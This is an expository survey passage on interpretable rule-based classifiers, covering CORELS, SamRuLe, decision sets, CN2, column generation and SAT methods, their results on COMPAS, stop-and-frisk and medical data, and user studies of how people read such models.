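- Every rule in the best list must classify at least a share lambda of all cases correctly, which is 10 borrowers here. Deleting a rule saves 0.01 and can't lose more cases than the rule got right. CORELS can therefore ignore rarer conditions from the start without risking the best list. According to Angelino and colleagues, such bounds don't hold for falling rule lists, which makes those harder to optimise.
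- The penalty alone must not exceed the best objective so far. Once CORELS has reached 0.21, it can ignore lists with more than 21 rules.
- Two partial lists with the same conditions in a different order leave the same people for later rules. CORELS keeps only the order that makes fewer errors. With 100 conditions and up to five rules, this reduces the maximum number of partial lists from about 9.1 billion to 390 million.
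- If 30 borrowers give the same answers to every test and 10 of them defaulted, any list will misclassify at least 10 of them. CORELS adds up these unavoidable errors among the people whom the partial list doesn't yet cover. Only a new feature or a finer cut could remove them.

Angelino and colleagues say they couldn't solve most problems of reasonable size without the bound on reordered lists. They also timed CORELS on records of police stops in New York, with 46 candidate conditions.

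| Lambda | Rules in the best list | Time to find the list | Total time, including the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 1,600 seconds |

CORELS spends most of its running time proving that its rule list is optimal. A developer who stopped it early would often have the best list, but no proof that it was the best.

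### What the certificate covers

When CORELS finishes, it gives a certificate of optimality, which means that no other list made from the supplied candidate conditions has a lower objective on the training data at the chosen lambda. If the developer cut age into 21 to 22 and 23 to 25, the certificate doesn't cover a list with the test "under 24". It also doesn't cover lists whose conditions combine three tests if she allowed only two, or lists that use features she never collected. The certificate applies only to the training data, so she still has to measure how well the list predicts new cases.

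### Rule lists against COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues wanted to know whether a readable model could match COMPAS, the secret risk score. They used records that ProPublica had analysed, covering people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014. In the 6,907 complete records, 46% of people faced a new criminal charge within two years. The models predict whether a person will face such a charge, which is an imperfect measure of crime.

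The records were split into ten parts, and CORELS was trained ten times, each time with a different part held out for testing. With lambda at 0.005, a rule had to correct about 31 errors in the training data to offset the penalty for adding it. In seven of the ten runs, the best list was the following one or very similar to it.

```
IF aged 18 to 20 AND male                        THEN predict a new charge
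ELSE IF aged 21 to 22 AND 2 or 3 prior offences  THEN predict a new charge
ELSE IF more than 3 prior offences               THEN predict a new charge
ELSE                                             predict no new charge
```

The lists from the other three runs had a fourth rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. With smaller values of lambda, the lists grew longer and varied more between runs. When CORELS could use only age and prior offences, it found the same list in all ten runs. That list predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three.

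The lists trained with lambda at 0.005 classified 66.5% of the people in the test data correctly on average, and COMPAS classified 66.0% correctly. This difference is much smaller than the variation between test sets. Logistic regression, random forests and the other methods in the comparison weren't significantly more accurate. The list restricted to two features had similar accuracy.

None of these models is very accurate. Predicting "no new charge" for everyone would be right 54% of the time. The comparison also favours rule lists in two ways. CORELS learned from Broward County records, whereas COMPAS was a finished commercial product. Angelino and colleagues also reduced COMPAS's 1-to-10 score to a yes or no by counting 5 and above as a prediction of a new charge. A court that uses all ten levels gets a ranking that a yes/no list doesn't provide. Even so, the answers to the more than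 130 questions COMPAS requires gave no visible advantage over age, sex and prior offences for this yes/no prediction.

In a version of the experiment that included race as a feature, none of the best lists used it. Yet both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted a new charge much more often for Black people than for white people. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this is because Black people in the data were younger and had more past crimes on average (4.4 compared with 2.6). They claim only that a transparent model makes fairness easier to debate, not that their lists are fair.

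### When the order matters

The order of the three rules above doesn't affect the predictions. All three predict a new charge, so the list is equivalent to "predict a new charge if at least one of these conditions is true", and a reader can understand each rule without looking at the others. The order affects only which reason the list gives when someone meets more than one condition. For example, a 19-year-old man with five prior offences meets the first and third conditions, but the list gives only his age and sex as the reason.

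Order matters when the rules predict different outcomes. Angelino and colleagues also used CORELS to predict whether New York police would find a weapon on a person they had stopped and then frisked or searched. With lambda at 0.01, the best list had two rules, both of which predicted a weapon. With lambda at 0.005, the typical list had four rules with mixed predictions:

```
IF stopped over a suspicious object    THEN predict a weapon
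ELSE IF in the transit system          THEN predict a weapon
ELSE IF in public housing              THEN predict no weapon
ELSE IF in Manhattan                   THEN predict a weapon
ELSE                                   predict no weapon
```

Each later rule applies only to stops that failed every earlier condition. We can write these hidden negations out in full.

| Condition as written | Stops that the line decides | Prediction |
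|---|---|---|
| Suspicious object | All stops over a suspicious object | Weapon |
| Transit system | In the transit system AND NOT over a suspicious object | Weapon |
| Public housing | In public housing AND NOT over a suspicious object AND NOT in the transit system | No weapon |
| Manhattan | In Manhattan AND NOT over a suspicious object AND NOT in the transit system AND NOT in public housing | Weapon |
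| Default | All other stops | No weapon |

Someone who read only the Manhattan rule would expect the model to predict a weapon for a stop in Manhattan public housing. But unless the stop was over a suspicious object, the model predicts no weapon. Swapping the last two rules would change the prediction for these stops.

The tenth rule in a list applies only when the conditions of the first nine are all false. If an earlier condition combines two tests with "and", its negation contains an "or". On the Titanic, for example, a passenger who isn't both adult and male is either female or a child. Later rules can therefore be hard to understand even when the list is quick to apply, and user tests can show how much trouble this causes. Angelino and colleagues treat ten rules as a rough upper limit for an interpretable list.

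A rule in this list predicts "weapon" when weapons are more common than average among the stops it decides. The chance of a weapon could still be only 5%, and the printed list doesn't show this. The rules work this way because Angelino and colleagues resampled the training data until about half of the cases involved a weapon. Police found weapons in only 3.3% of the 325,800 searches, so without resampling, CORELS would have faced the same problem as with the lender's rare defaults.

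The CORELS lists were compared with a point score from earlier research, which gives 3 points for a suspicious object and 1 each for a suspicious bulge and for sights or sounds of criminal activity. Following any of the CORELS lists would have found at least 40% of the weapons by searching less than a quarter of the people. Searching everyone who scored at least 2 points would have found less than 25% of the weapons. Searching everyone who scored at least 1 point would have found about as many as the best CORELS list, but would have meant searching more than 30% of the people. Some of the lists could use the location of the stop, which the score ignores, so the comparison is not purely between rules and points.

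### Larger datasets

CORELS can handle hundreds of candidate conditions and many thousands of cases, but its search can become impractical on larger problems. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) still describe scalability as an important challenge for such exact methods, though they expect solvers to keep improving.

SamRuLe, the method of Pellegrina and Vandin, draws a random sample of the cases and runs an exact algorithm such as CORELS on the sample alone. The danger is that the best list for the sample may be a bad one for the full dataset. They prove how large the sample must be for the following guarantee to hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%:

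```
objective of the list found  <=  best objective + epsilon * max(best objective, theta)
```

The developer chooses epsilon and theta. With epsilon at 0.5 and theta at 0.025, the objective of the list found is at most 50% above the best possible objective, or at most 0.0125 above it if the best is below 0.025.

The required sample size depends on the guarantee the developer wants, the permitted size of the list and, weakly, the number of features, but not on the size of the dataset. One of the test datasets has 11 million records and 531 yes/no features. For lists of up to three rules with one test each, the formula gives a required sample of about 30,000 records at the settings above.

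The same formula shows when sampling doesn't help. Another test dataset, on predicting high incomes, has 175 yes/no features. For lists of up to four rules with one test each, the formula requires a sample of about 32,500 people, almost all of the 32,561 in the original dataset. Pellegrina and Vandin enlarged this dataset by copying each person 100 times, and they enlarged six of their eight datasets by copying. Copying doesn't change which list is best, so it is a reasonable way to test speed on large tables. However, the reported speed-ups of up to two orders of magnitude over CORELS don't carry over to the original small tables. Their main comparisons allowed only one test per rule and three to eight rules per list. In a smaller experiment with up to three tests per rule, SamRuLe was still practical.

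The lists were much better than the guarantee requires. On the income data, the best objective is 0.176, so the guarantee would allow up to 0.264 with the settings above. In ten runs, SamRuLe found either the best list or one of two variants with objectives of 0.1763 and 0.1775. A faster Bayesian method without a guarantee did worse, at 0.238, because its list left out capital gains, an important sign of a high income.

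The two variants differ from the best list only in their second rule. One predicts a low income for young people and the other for people who work few hours a week. For practical purposes the lists are equally good, but someone the second rule covers could get a different reason for their prediction depending on which cases happened to be in the sample.

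## Decision sets

Because a rule list is ordered, each rule after the first has a hidden condition that no earlier rule applied. The rules in a decision set have no order, so a reader can interpret each one on its own, but the model needs another way to classify people who satisfy several rules or none.

*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) defines a decision set as a collection of pairs, each containing a class and a condition of the kind used in rule lists.

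- If exactly one condition is true, the case gets the class of that rule.
- If no condition is true, the case gets the default class.
- If several conditions are true, a tie-breaking function chooses the class.

The developer chooses the default class and the tie-breaking function. Lakkaraju and colleagues used the most common class in the training data as the default, but they suggest the rarest class where a missed case is costly, as in fraud detection. They settled ties in favour of the rule with the highest F1 score. This score combines precision, the share of the cases a rule covers that belong to its class, with recall, the share of the class that the rule covers:

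```
F1 = 2 * precision * recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose 400 of a lender's 1,000 borrowers defaulted, and the decision set has two rules.

| Rule | Borrowers covered | Of these, correctly | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF missed a payment THEN predict default | 300 | 250 | 83% | 63% | 0.71 |
| IF owns a home THEN predict repayment | 500 | 380 | 76% | 63% | 0.69 |

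If 100 homeowners missed a payment, both rules apply to them, so the rules overlap on these 100 people. The model predicts default for them because the first rule has the higher F1 score. The second rule therefore decides only the cases of homeowners who have not missed a payment, although the rule does not include that condition. *PyIDS*, Filip and Kliegr's (2019) implementation of the 2016 method, sorts the rules by F1 and uses the first one that matches. With this tie-break, a decision set works as a rule list ordered by F1, but the reader can't see that order.

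Another 300 borrowers satisfy neither rule, so the model predicts repayment, its default class. The only reason the lender can give them is that no rule applied.

In the datasets Lakkaraju and colleagues used, the default class or the tie-break decided 14% to 22% of cases. Some of the ties may have been harmless because the rules predicted the same class. Still, the claim that people can read each rule on its own holds only for the other 78% to 86% of cases.

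### CN2 and the problem of conflicts

CN2 is a classic algorithm that Clark and Niblett designed to find simple, comprehensible rules in noisy data (*The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, 1989). The original version learned rule lists, and *Rule Induction with CN2* (Clark and Boswell, 1991) added a version that learns unordered rules. CN2 works greedily. It looks for one good rule, sets aside the cases that rule covers, and looks for the next rule among the rest.

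Clark and Boswell also replaced entropy, CN2's original measure of rule quality, with the Laplace estimate. Entropy favors rules whose cases all belong to one class, so a rule that covers two borrowers who both defaulted gets a perfect score. The Laplace estimate adds one imaginary case for each class, as Bayesian rule lists do. The two-borrower rule then scores 3/4, or 75%, while a rule that is right about 95 of 100 borrowers scores 96/102, or 94%.

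When unordered rules that apply to the same case predict different classes, CN2 adds up the training cases those rules cover in each class and predicts the most frequent class.

| Rule predicts | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 20 | 5 |
| Default | 30 | 10 |
| Repayment | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 65 |

CN2 predicts repayment, because the totals are 65 for repayment and 60 for default. A majority vote among the same rules would predict default, so an applicant can't work out her own result from the printed rules without knowing which method is used. In *Methods for Rule Conflict Resolution*, Lindgren compared nine ways of settling conflicts and found that a new one, Recursive Induction, gave the best results.

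### The seven terms of the 2016 objective

Lakkaraju and colleagues made overlap part of the objective, whereas CN2 does nothing to limit it. Their method first mines every condition that applies to at least 1% of the training cases and pairs each condition with every class. It then searches for the subset of these candidate rules with the highest score, a weighted sum of seven terms. The last column shows what each term counts for the lender's two rules.

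| Term | What it counts | Lender's two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Few rules | Rules in the set | 2 |
| Short rules | Tests in all the rules together | 2 |
| Little overlap within a class | Cases shared by rules that predict the same class | 0 |
| Little overlap between classes | Cases shared by rules that predict different classes | 100 |
| Every class covered | Classes that at least one rule predicts | 2 |
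| Precision | Cases that a rule covers wrongly | 170 |
| Recall | Cases that at least one rule covers correctly | 630 |

A good set has high values for two terms, the number of classes covered and recall, and low values for the other five. The method subtracts each of those five from a fixed maximum, so that a higher value is always better.

The objective has two terms for overlap so that developers can weight them separately. Overlap between rules for the same class affects only which reason a person gets, while overlap between rules for different classes can change the prediction. Without the term for covered classes, a method could leave a rare outcome, such as an uncommon disease, to the default prediction and never include a rule for it.

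The developer has to choose the seven weights. Lakkaraju and colleagues set aside 5% of their data and searched for the weights that gave the highest AUC on it, rejecting any decision set that had more than 15 rules or left more than 15% of cases uncovered. Filip and Kliegr point out that the weights are hard to set by hand because the terms have different scales.

### How the search works

The objective is submodular, which means that a rule adds less to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it:

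```
score(small set + rule) - score(small set)
    >=  score(large set + rule) - score(large set)
```

The recall term is submodular because a rule adds less to it when other rules already cover some of the same cases correctly. A rule that correctly covers 100 defaulters adds 100 to the term if the set is empty, but only 20 if other rules already cover 80 of them. The overlap terms are also submodular because a new rule has more rules to overlap with in a larger set, which can increase its penalty. The penalties for adding a rule, for its length and for the cases it wrongly covers are the same in any set. A weighted sum of these terms is still submodular as long as no weight is negative.

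A new rule can also lower the score, so a search that only adds rules can get stuck with bad ones. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so Lakkaraju and colleagues use smooth local search, an approximate method that can add and drop rules.

1. It starts with an empty working set.
2. It draws many random sets of candidate rules. A rule in the working set has a two-in-three chance of entering each draw, and any other rule has a one-in-three chance.
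3. For each candidate, it estimates how much the rule raises or lowers the score of these random sets on average.
4. If a rule outside the working set raises the score by more than a small threshold, the algorithm adds it. If there is no such rule, it drops a rule that lowers the score by more than the threshold. After either change, it returns to step 2.
5. When no rule qualifies, one run draws the final decision set at random with the chances in step 2. Another run returns all the rules outside its working set. The developer keeps whichever result has the higher score.

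Averaging over random sets makes each choice depend less on one particular combination of rules. But with 300 candidates, the final draw returns at least 100 rules on average, because even rejected rules have a one-in-three chance of being included. Filip and Kliegr found that the draw can also produce quite different decision sets in repeated runs. Both their code and the original code include a deterministic search as an alternative.

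Smooth local search guarantees that the better of the two results has an expected score of at least about 2/5 of the highest possible score. However, even a decision set with no rules can score that high. With 1,000 borrowers, 100 candidate conditions with up to three tests each, and equal weights, the fixed maximum in each overlap term is 1,000 × 100², or 10 million. An empty set gets all of it, and recall can add at most 1,000, so the empty set would reach more than 99.99% of the highest possible score. Other weights could make the guarantee harder to meet, but it still wouldn't set a minimum for how many cases the rules classify correctly. It is also much weaker than the certificate of optimality from CORELS.

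### Results on bail, student and medical data

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on three datasets.

- The bail data cover 86,152 defendants released by American state courts. The model predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear, commit a non-violent crime, commit a violent crime or do none of these.
- The student data cover 21,713 pupils, who graduated on time, graduated late or dropped out.
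- The medical data cover 150,743 patients with one of six diseases.

The AUC in the table is an average over the classes.

| Method | Bail | Students | Medical | Size of medical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable Decision Sets | 69.8% | 75.1% | 61.2% | 12 rules |
| Bayesian rule lists | 67.2% | 72.5% | 59.2% | 11 rules |
| CN2 | 71.0% | 76.4% | 64.8% | 38 rules |
| Decision tree | 70.1% | 75.3% | 63.3% | not reported |
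| Logistic regression | 66.4% | 73.8% | 60.0% | not reported |
| Random forest | 70.9% | 77.1% | 63.9% | 50 trees |

CN2 had a higher AUC than the new method on all three datasets. The differences were small for bail and students, and Lakkaraju and colleagues call those results comparable. On the medical data, where none of the models predicted disease well, the new method's AUC was 3.6 percentage points lower than CN2's, but its model was much shorter. It had 12 rules with an average of 3.2 tests each, while CN2's had 38 rules with an average of 9.8.

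The size comparison is somewhat uneven, because the tuning rejected decision sets with more than 15 rules, while CN2's only limit was ten tests per rule. The decision set's coverage of rare diseases is a clearer advantage. It had at least one rule for each of the six diseases, but the Bayesian rule list had none for two rare blood cancers.

Lakkaraju and colleagues also removed parts of the objective and retrained the model on the medical data. Without the two terms for few and short rules, the AUC rose to 63.6% and the average rule grew to 6.9 tests. Most of the gap to CN2 therefore comes from keeping the rules few and short. Removing the overlap terms raised their measure of overlap from 0.09 to 0.16 but barely changed the AUC. Without the term for covering every class, the model had no rule for myelofibrosis, one of the blood cancers.

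A user study in the same paper found the decision sets easier to read than rule lists, although some conditions in the paper's example use rescaled values, such as a BMI of at least 0.2.

Other researchers have had trouble running the method. Filip and Kliegr couldn't use the original datasets, which aren't public. Their implementation was up to several orders of magnitude faster than the original code, but it didn't scale to some larger datasets as the 2016 experiments had led them to expect. Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, found the original code impractically slow with more than 1,000 candidate rules. On the seven datasets where they could run it, its accuracy was mostly poor, including 65% on a banknote dataset where the other rule-set methods reached about 99%. They suspect that the code handles their numerical tests badly, so the poor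 accuracy may be due more to the software than to the objective.

### Rules for only one class

Overlapping rules can't conflict if they all predict the same class. The lender's first decision set had this form, with two rules that both predicted loan default. Researchers call such a model an "or of ands" or a rule set. It predicts the fallback class only when no rule applies.

The disadvantage is that one class is harder to explain than the other. One rule is enough to explain a refusal, but an approved applicant has to check that no rule applies to her. This is a problem for a doctor who needs a reason for both diagnoses.

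**Bayesian rule sets.** *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2017) uses priors to favour rule sets of the size and shape the developer wants, much as Bayesian rule lists do. It looks for the single most probable set and uses mathematical bounds to discard parts of the search space. An earlier version, *Or's of And's for Interpretable Classification, with Application to Context-Aware Recommender Systems* (2015), describes the search as simulated annealing. The algorithm makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse set to escape a dead end, but less often as the search goes on. At each step, one variant either adds a whole rule from a mined pool or removes one from the set. The other adds or removes a single test, so it doesn't need a pool.

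**Column generation.** With 30 yes/no features, there are more than a billion possible "and" conditions. Dash and colleagues search all of them without listing them. Their objective counts one error for each defaulter whom no rule covers and one error for each rule that covers someone who repaid, so a repayer covered by three rules adds three errors. The developer sets a complexity budget, which limits the number of rules plus the number of tests. The lender's rule set has two rules and three tests, so it uses five units of the budget.

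The algorithm starts with a few rules and repeats two steps.

1. It solves a relaxed version of the problem in which it may use fractions of rules. The solution assigns a price to each defaulter, which is high if covering her would help a lot, and a price to each unit of complexity.
2. It searches for a missing rule that would improve the solution. Suppose a rule covers 12 defaulters with a price of 0.5 each and 3 people who repaid, and uses three units of complexity at 0.4 each. Its net cost is 3 - 6 + 1.2 = -1.8. A negative cost means that the rule may improve the solution, so the algorithm adds it.

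When no missing rule could improve the relaxed solution, the algorithm has solved the relaxed problem for all possible rules. If that solution includes each rule either fully or not at all, it is also the best rule set under this objective. Otherwise, its value is a lower bound on the objective, and a solver picks the best set from the rules generated so far. Dash and colleagues could complete this procedure for datasets with up to a couple of thousand cases and a few hundred yes/no features. For larger datasets, they used time limits, random samples and a greedy search, so they usually could not prove that their rule set was the best.

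They compared the method with RIPPER, a fast greedy rule learner from 1995, on 15 datasets. Its accuracy was never more than one percentage point below RIPPER's. On bank marketing data, it reached 90.0% accuracy with a complexity of 10, while RIPPER reached 89.9% with a complexity of 56. However, tuning for accuracy alone sometimes produced very long rule sets. On data about high incomes, the complexity was 88, and few people would want to read a rule set that long in full.

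A SAT solver looks for true/false values that satisfy a list of logical constraints. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2020) uses one to find rules for every class. It measures size as the total number of tests plus the number of rules, because three rules with 100 tests each are probably harder to understand than five rules with 20 each. The solver checks whether a decision set of size 1 can classify all the training cases correctly, then size 2, and so on until it finds one that can.

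For the lender's eight kinds of applicant, the answer is 11:

```
IF missed a payment                     THEN predict default
IF high debt AND new job                THEN predict default
IF NOT missed a payment AND NOT high debt  THEN predict repayment
IF NOT missed a payment AND NOT new job    THEN predict repayment
```

The rules for default alone have a size of 5. The other two rules make the model longer, but they also give every approved applicant a short reason for the decision.

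Yu and colleagues count a case as misclassified if no rule covers it or if any rule for the wrong class does. They don't use a tie-break, so the case is an error even when a rule for the right class also covers it. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) defines errors the same way. This test is stricter than the 2016 paper's, and it suits readers who want to trust each rule on its own.

Finding a decision set that agrees perfectly with the training data often takes too long, so Yu and colleagues also minimise errors plus a penalty on size. They tested the methods on 1,065 training sets made from 71 datasets, with a limit of 30 minutes each. With the strongest penalty, the solver finished on 1,024 of them, and its decision sets had an average size of 4.2, compared with 35 for RIPPER and 598 for CN2.

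These sets are less impressive than their small size suggests. More than 400 of them contained no tests and gave every case the same class. Their accuracy averaged 60.9%, compared with 68.1% for RIPPER, counting unfinished runs as zero. On the datasets that every method could solve, the averages were 67.4% and 80.5%. Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe the accuracy as comparable.

### What recent methods improve

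Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, ran the 2016 method on 12 datasets and found that its rules covered only 35% of the test cases on average, and 6% on the income data. The method assigned the default class to the rest, a far larger share than the 14% to 22% that Lakkaraju and colleagues had reported for defaults and ties together. The studies used different candidate rules and weights, so the contrast shows mainly that good coverage on one dataset doesn't carry over to others. High accuracy can hide low coverage, since the default is usually right when one class is common.

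Their main algorithm aims to cover as many cases as possible. It keeps only candidate rules that are accurate and short enough, picks the one that covers the most cases, discards candidates that overlap too much with it, and repeats. The developer sets limits on accuracy, length, overlap and the number of rules, and these limits are easier to understand than seven weights.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average coverage | Average number of rules |
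|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable Decision Sets | 82% | 35% | 8 |
| RIPPER | 80% | 31% | 7 |
| Antony and colleagues, main algorithm | 85% | 97% | 7 |
| Antony and colleagues, faster variant | 84% | 91% | 7 |

The main algorithm was within three percentage points of a random forest on every dataset. But Antony and colleagues tried only loose limits on overlap, which let another rule cover between 40% and 80% of a rule's cases, and they don't include overlap in their summary of the results. The rules now cover more cases, but two rules that disagree may apply to the same case. Conflicts are still common elsewhere; *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) found them in rules learned by well-known toolkits.

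Other work extends column generation. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) added fairness constraints. *Exact and Efficient Methods for Identifying Carcinogenic Multi-Hit Gene Combinations* (2026) looks for combinations of genes that distinguish cancer samples, and treats each combination as a rule. When the relaxed solution uses fractions of rules, its algorithm keeps generating rules inside a branch-and-bound search, which guarantees the best rule set if it finishes. Dash and colleagues had considered this approach too computationally demanding for general use. An earlier method for the gene problem enumerated combinations and needed around 150,000 processor cores.

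Some methods produce less than a full classifier. *Optimal Pattern Detection Tree for Symbolic Rule-Based Classification* (2026) searches for the single best rule and lets an expert set in advance how many errors to accept in exchange for wider coverage. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) uses rule sets to describe the people who benefit most from a treatment, and limits the length of each rule and the total number of tests.

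Vidal and Ferry describe a 2025 method by Röber and colleagues for large datasets. It also generates rules as needed, but finds them with a fast decision-tree heuristic instead of an exact search. It gives each rule a weight and adds up the weights of the rules that apply. An applicant's explanation is then a sum, as in a point score, and she may need to read several rules to understand one decision.

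## How well people read these models

Developers keep these models small because they expect short models to be easier to read. Experiments with readers partly support this, but how well people do depends on the task as well as the model's length.

### Describing a class from its rules

For the user study in their 2016 paper, Lakkaraju and colleagues recruited 47 students from a data-mining course at Stanford, who already knew how if-then-else statements work. Each student saw one model trained on the medical data, either a decision set or a Bayesian rule list, and answered twelve questions about it. For two questions, students wrote a description of the patients with a particular disease. The other ten were true/false questions about patients for whom students were given only a few facts, such as whether a smoker with a respiratory illness is certain to have lung cancer. The answer to that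 question is no, because the rule also requires an age of at least 50.

| | Decision set | Bayesian rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |
| Correct true/false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true/false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

If about half of the students saw the rule list, they wrote only about eight correct descriptions of it, so the average time and word count for those descriptions are rough estimates. The difference in accuracy, however, is far larger than its margin of error.

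Students with the decision set mostly went wrong by describing only one of several rules for a disease or by leaving out a test. Students with the rule list also described too few rules. In addition, they forgot that a rule applies only when the earlier ones don't, or they described one disease in terms of another, for example by writing that a patient without lung cancer probably has depression. The first four lines of a rule list in the paper show the difficulty:

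```
IF respiratory illness AND smoker AND age at least 50   THEN lung cancer
ELSE IF at risk of depression                           THEN depression
ELSE IF BMI at least 0.2 AND age at least 60            THEN diabetes
ELSE IF headaches AND dizziness                         THEN depression
```

To describe the patients with depression, a student has to combine the second and fourth lines, leaving out anyone the lung cancer line covers and, from the fourth line, anyone the diabetes line covers. To find the prediction for one patient with a complete record, she only has to read down to the first line that applies. None of the twelve questions tested whether students could do this. The study shows that people describe classes badly from a rule list, but it doesn't show that they have trouble applying one to a single case, which is all a refused loan applicant needs to do.

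The two models also gave students different information, because the rule list had no rules for two of the six diseases. Length probably doesn't explain why students found the list harder, though. Lakkaraju and colleagues report an average rule length of 3.2 tests for the decision set and 8.5 for the list, but their count for each line of the list includes the tests in all the lines above it. If the list's 11 rules were about equally long, each had only about 1.4 tests as printed, and the whole list had about 16, compared with 38 in the decision set.

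The marking may have favoured the decision set. A correct description of a disease in the rule list had to include the exceptions that earlier lines create. Ties in a decision set create exceptions too, but the marking guideline in the paper mentions only "and", "or" and "else". A student who just listed the decision set's rules for a disease apparently got full marks, even if the model assigns some patients who match those rules to another disease.

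### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Two series of experiments tested what makes some decision sets harder to use than others. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues recruited 600 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, for the series reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018). Most of the same team then recruited another 900 for a larger series, reported in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019).

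The researchers wrote the decision sets by hand so that they could change one property at a time. They told participants that a machine-learning system had studied aliens and worked out which foods each alien likes or which drugs it needs. Nobody could fall back on what they knew about human diets or diseases, and a new alien for each question discouraged people from carrying anything over from the last one. The experiments varied these properties:

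- the number of lines, from 2 to 10, and the number of food or drug groups in each line's outcome, either 2 or 5
- how often the same input condition appeared in different lines
- the number of new concepts, from 1 to 5, and whether each concept had a name

A concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the decision set. The researchers either defined it once under a name or wrote it out wherever it was needed, as in this simplified version of one of their examples:

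```
Named:        IF checking the news OR coughing                 THEN windy
              IF weekend AND windy                             THEN fruit and grains

Written out:  IF weekend AND (checking the news OR coughing)   THEN fruit and grains
```

In the first series, people only did verification, judging whether a recommendation agreed with the rules. The second added simulation, in which they made the recommendation themselves, and a counterfactual task, in which they judged whether changing one fact would change the answer. The table gives the estimated effect of each change on the time people took to answer correctly. The ranges cover the food and drug versions.

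| Change to the decision set | 2018 experiments | 2019 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 seconds slower | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds slower |
| One more group in each outcome | 1.3 to 1.7 seconds slower | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds slower |
| One more appearance of the input conditions | 2.1 to 2.4 seconds slower | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds slower |
| One more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 seconds slower | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds slower |
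| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 12 to 15 seconds slower | 8 to 13 seconds slower |

Adding concepts and naming them had statistically significant effects in both versions of both series, while repeating conditions and lengthening outcomes mostly did not.

Naming concepts slowed people down considerably, although Narayanan and colleagues had expected it to save time by making later lines shorter. One possible reason is that a reader has to find the line that defines a named concept and then the line that uses it, whereas a concept written out in full needs only one line. Names also make the decision set longer, but the researchers think the slowdown was larger than the extra lines would cause.

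Named concepts may be easier for readers who already know them. Participants had to look up what "windy" meant for a particular alien, but a doctor already knows what "hypertension" means. Lage and colleagues leave open whether a familiar concept would have the same effect, and they cite an earlier study in which concepts that people recognised sometimes made simulation faster. The experiments are better evidence against inventing names for a single model than against using established ones.

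None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy in the 2019 experiments. In the 2018 drug version, accuracy fell as the decision set got longer but rose with more new concepts, perhaps because the concepts made people read more carefully. The instructions put accuracy before speed, so people could spend extra time on a hard question instead of getting it wrong. In pilot studies, time limits made accuracy much worse, so a nurse in a hurry might make mistakes where these participants only slowed down. The researchers also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 452 of the 600 people in the first series and 367 of the 900 in the second. This removed people who were rushing for the money, but probably also some who found the rules hard.

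People were mostly more satisfied when they could answer faster. In the 2019 experiments, they rated questions as harder when the decision set had more lines, longer outcomes or more concepts, and in one of the two versions also when the concepts were named. Lage and colleagues warn that these ratings may partly reflect pay, since online workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly.

The type of question mattered as much as the decision set. People took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions, and they got more of them wrong. Lage and colleagues suggest that people first work out the original answer and then repeat the process with the changed fact. A refused applicant faces this harder kind of question when she wants to know whether paying off her debt would have changed the decision.

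Lage and colleagues conclude that designers should worry less about repeated conditions and more about length and new concepts. They treat keeping rules from overlapping as a way to avoid repetition, but overlap and repetition are different. Rules overlap when the same applicant can satisfy both, as many do with "missed a payment" and "owns a home", which share no condition. The rules "high debt and new job" and "high debt and old job" repeat a condition, but no applicant satisfies both. The experiments didn't vary how often rules conflict, so they don't show that overlap is harmless.

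These findings also don't show that a decision set is the best format. Lage and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on credit scoring in which people preferred decision tables to other models and used them more accurately.

### Simulating a model and noticing its errors

Someone who can work out a model's prediction may still not notice that it is bad. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both abilities with linear regression models that predict apartment prices in New York. Because these models predict a price, the experiments don't test whether people understand log-odds.

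In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 online participants to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features, with its coefficients either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its size and how many bedrooms and bathrooms it had. The researchers built the two models to be almost equally accurate and chose ordinary apartments for which both gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference between the four groups on these apartments came from how the model was presented.

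After practising on ten apartments, participants went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model simulated it best. People who saw all eight coefficients of the larger model did worst, even compared with those who saw no coefficients. The researchers made this comparison with the no-coefficient groups only after looking at the results, but the difference appeared again in their next experiment. Eight features are more than RiskSLIM was allowed in its tests, but very few for machine learning. A point score with eight features might be easier to simulate, because it only requires adding small whole numbers, while these participants had to multiply square footage and other quantities by dollar amounts.

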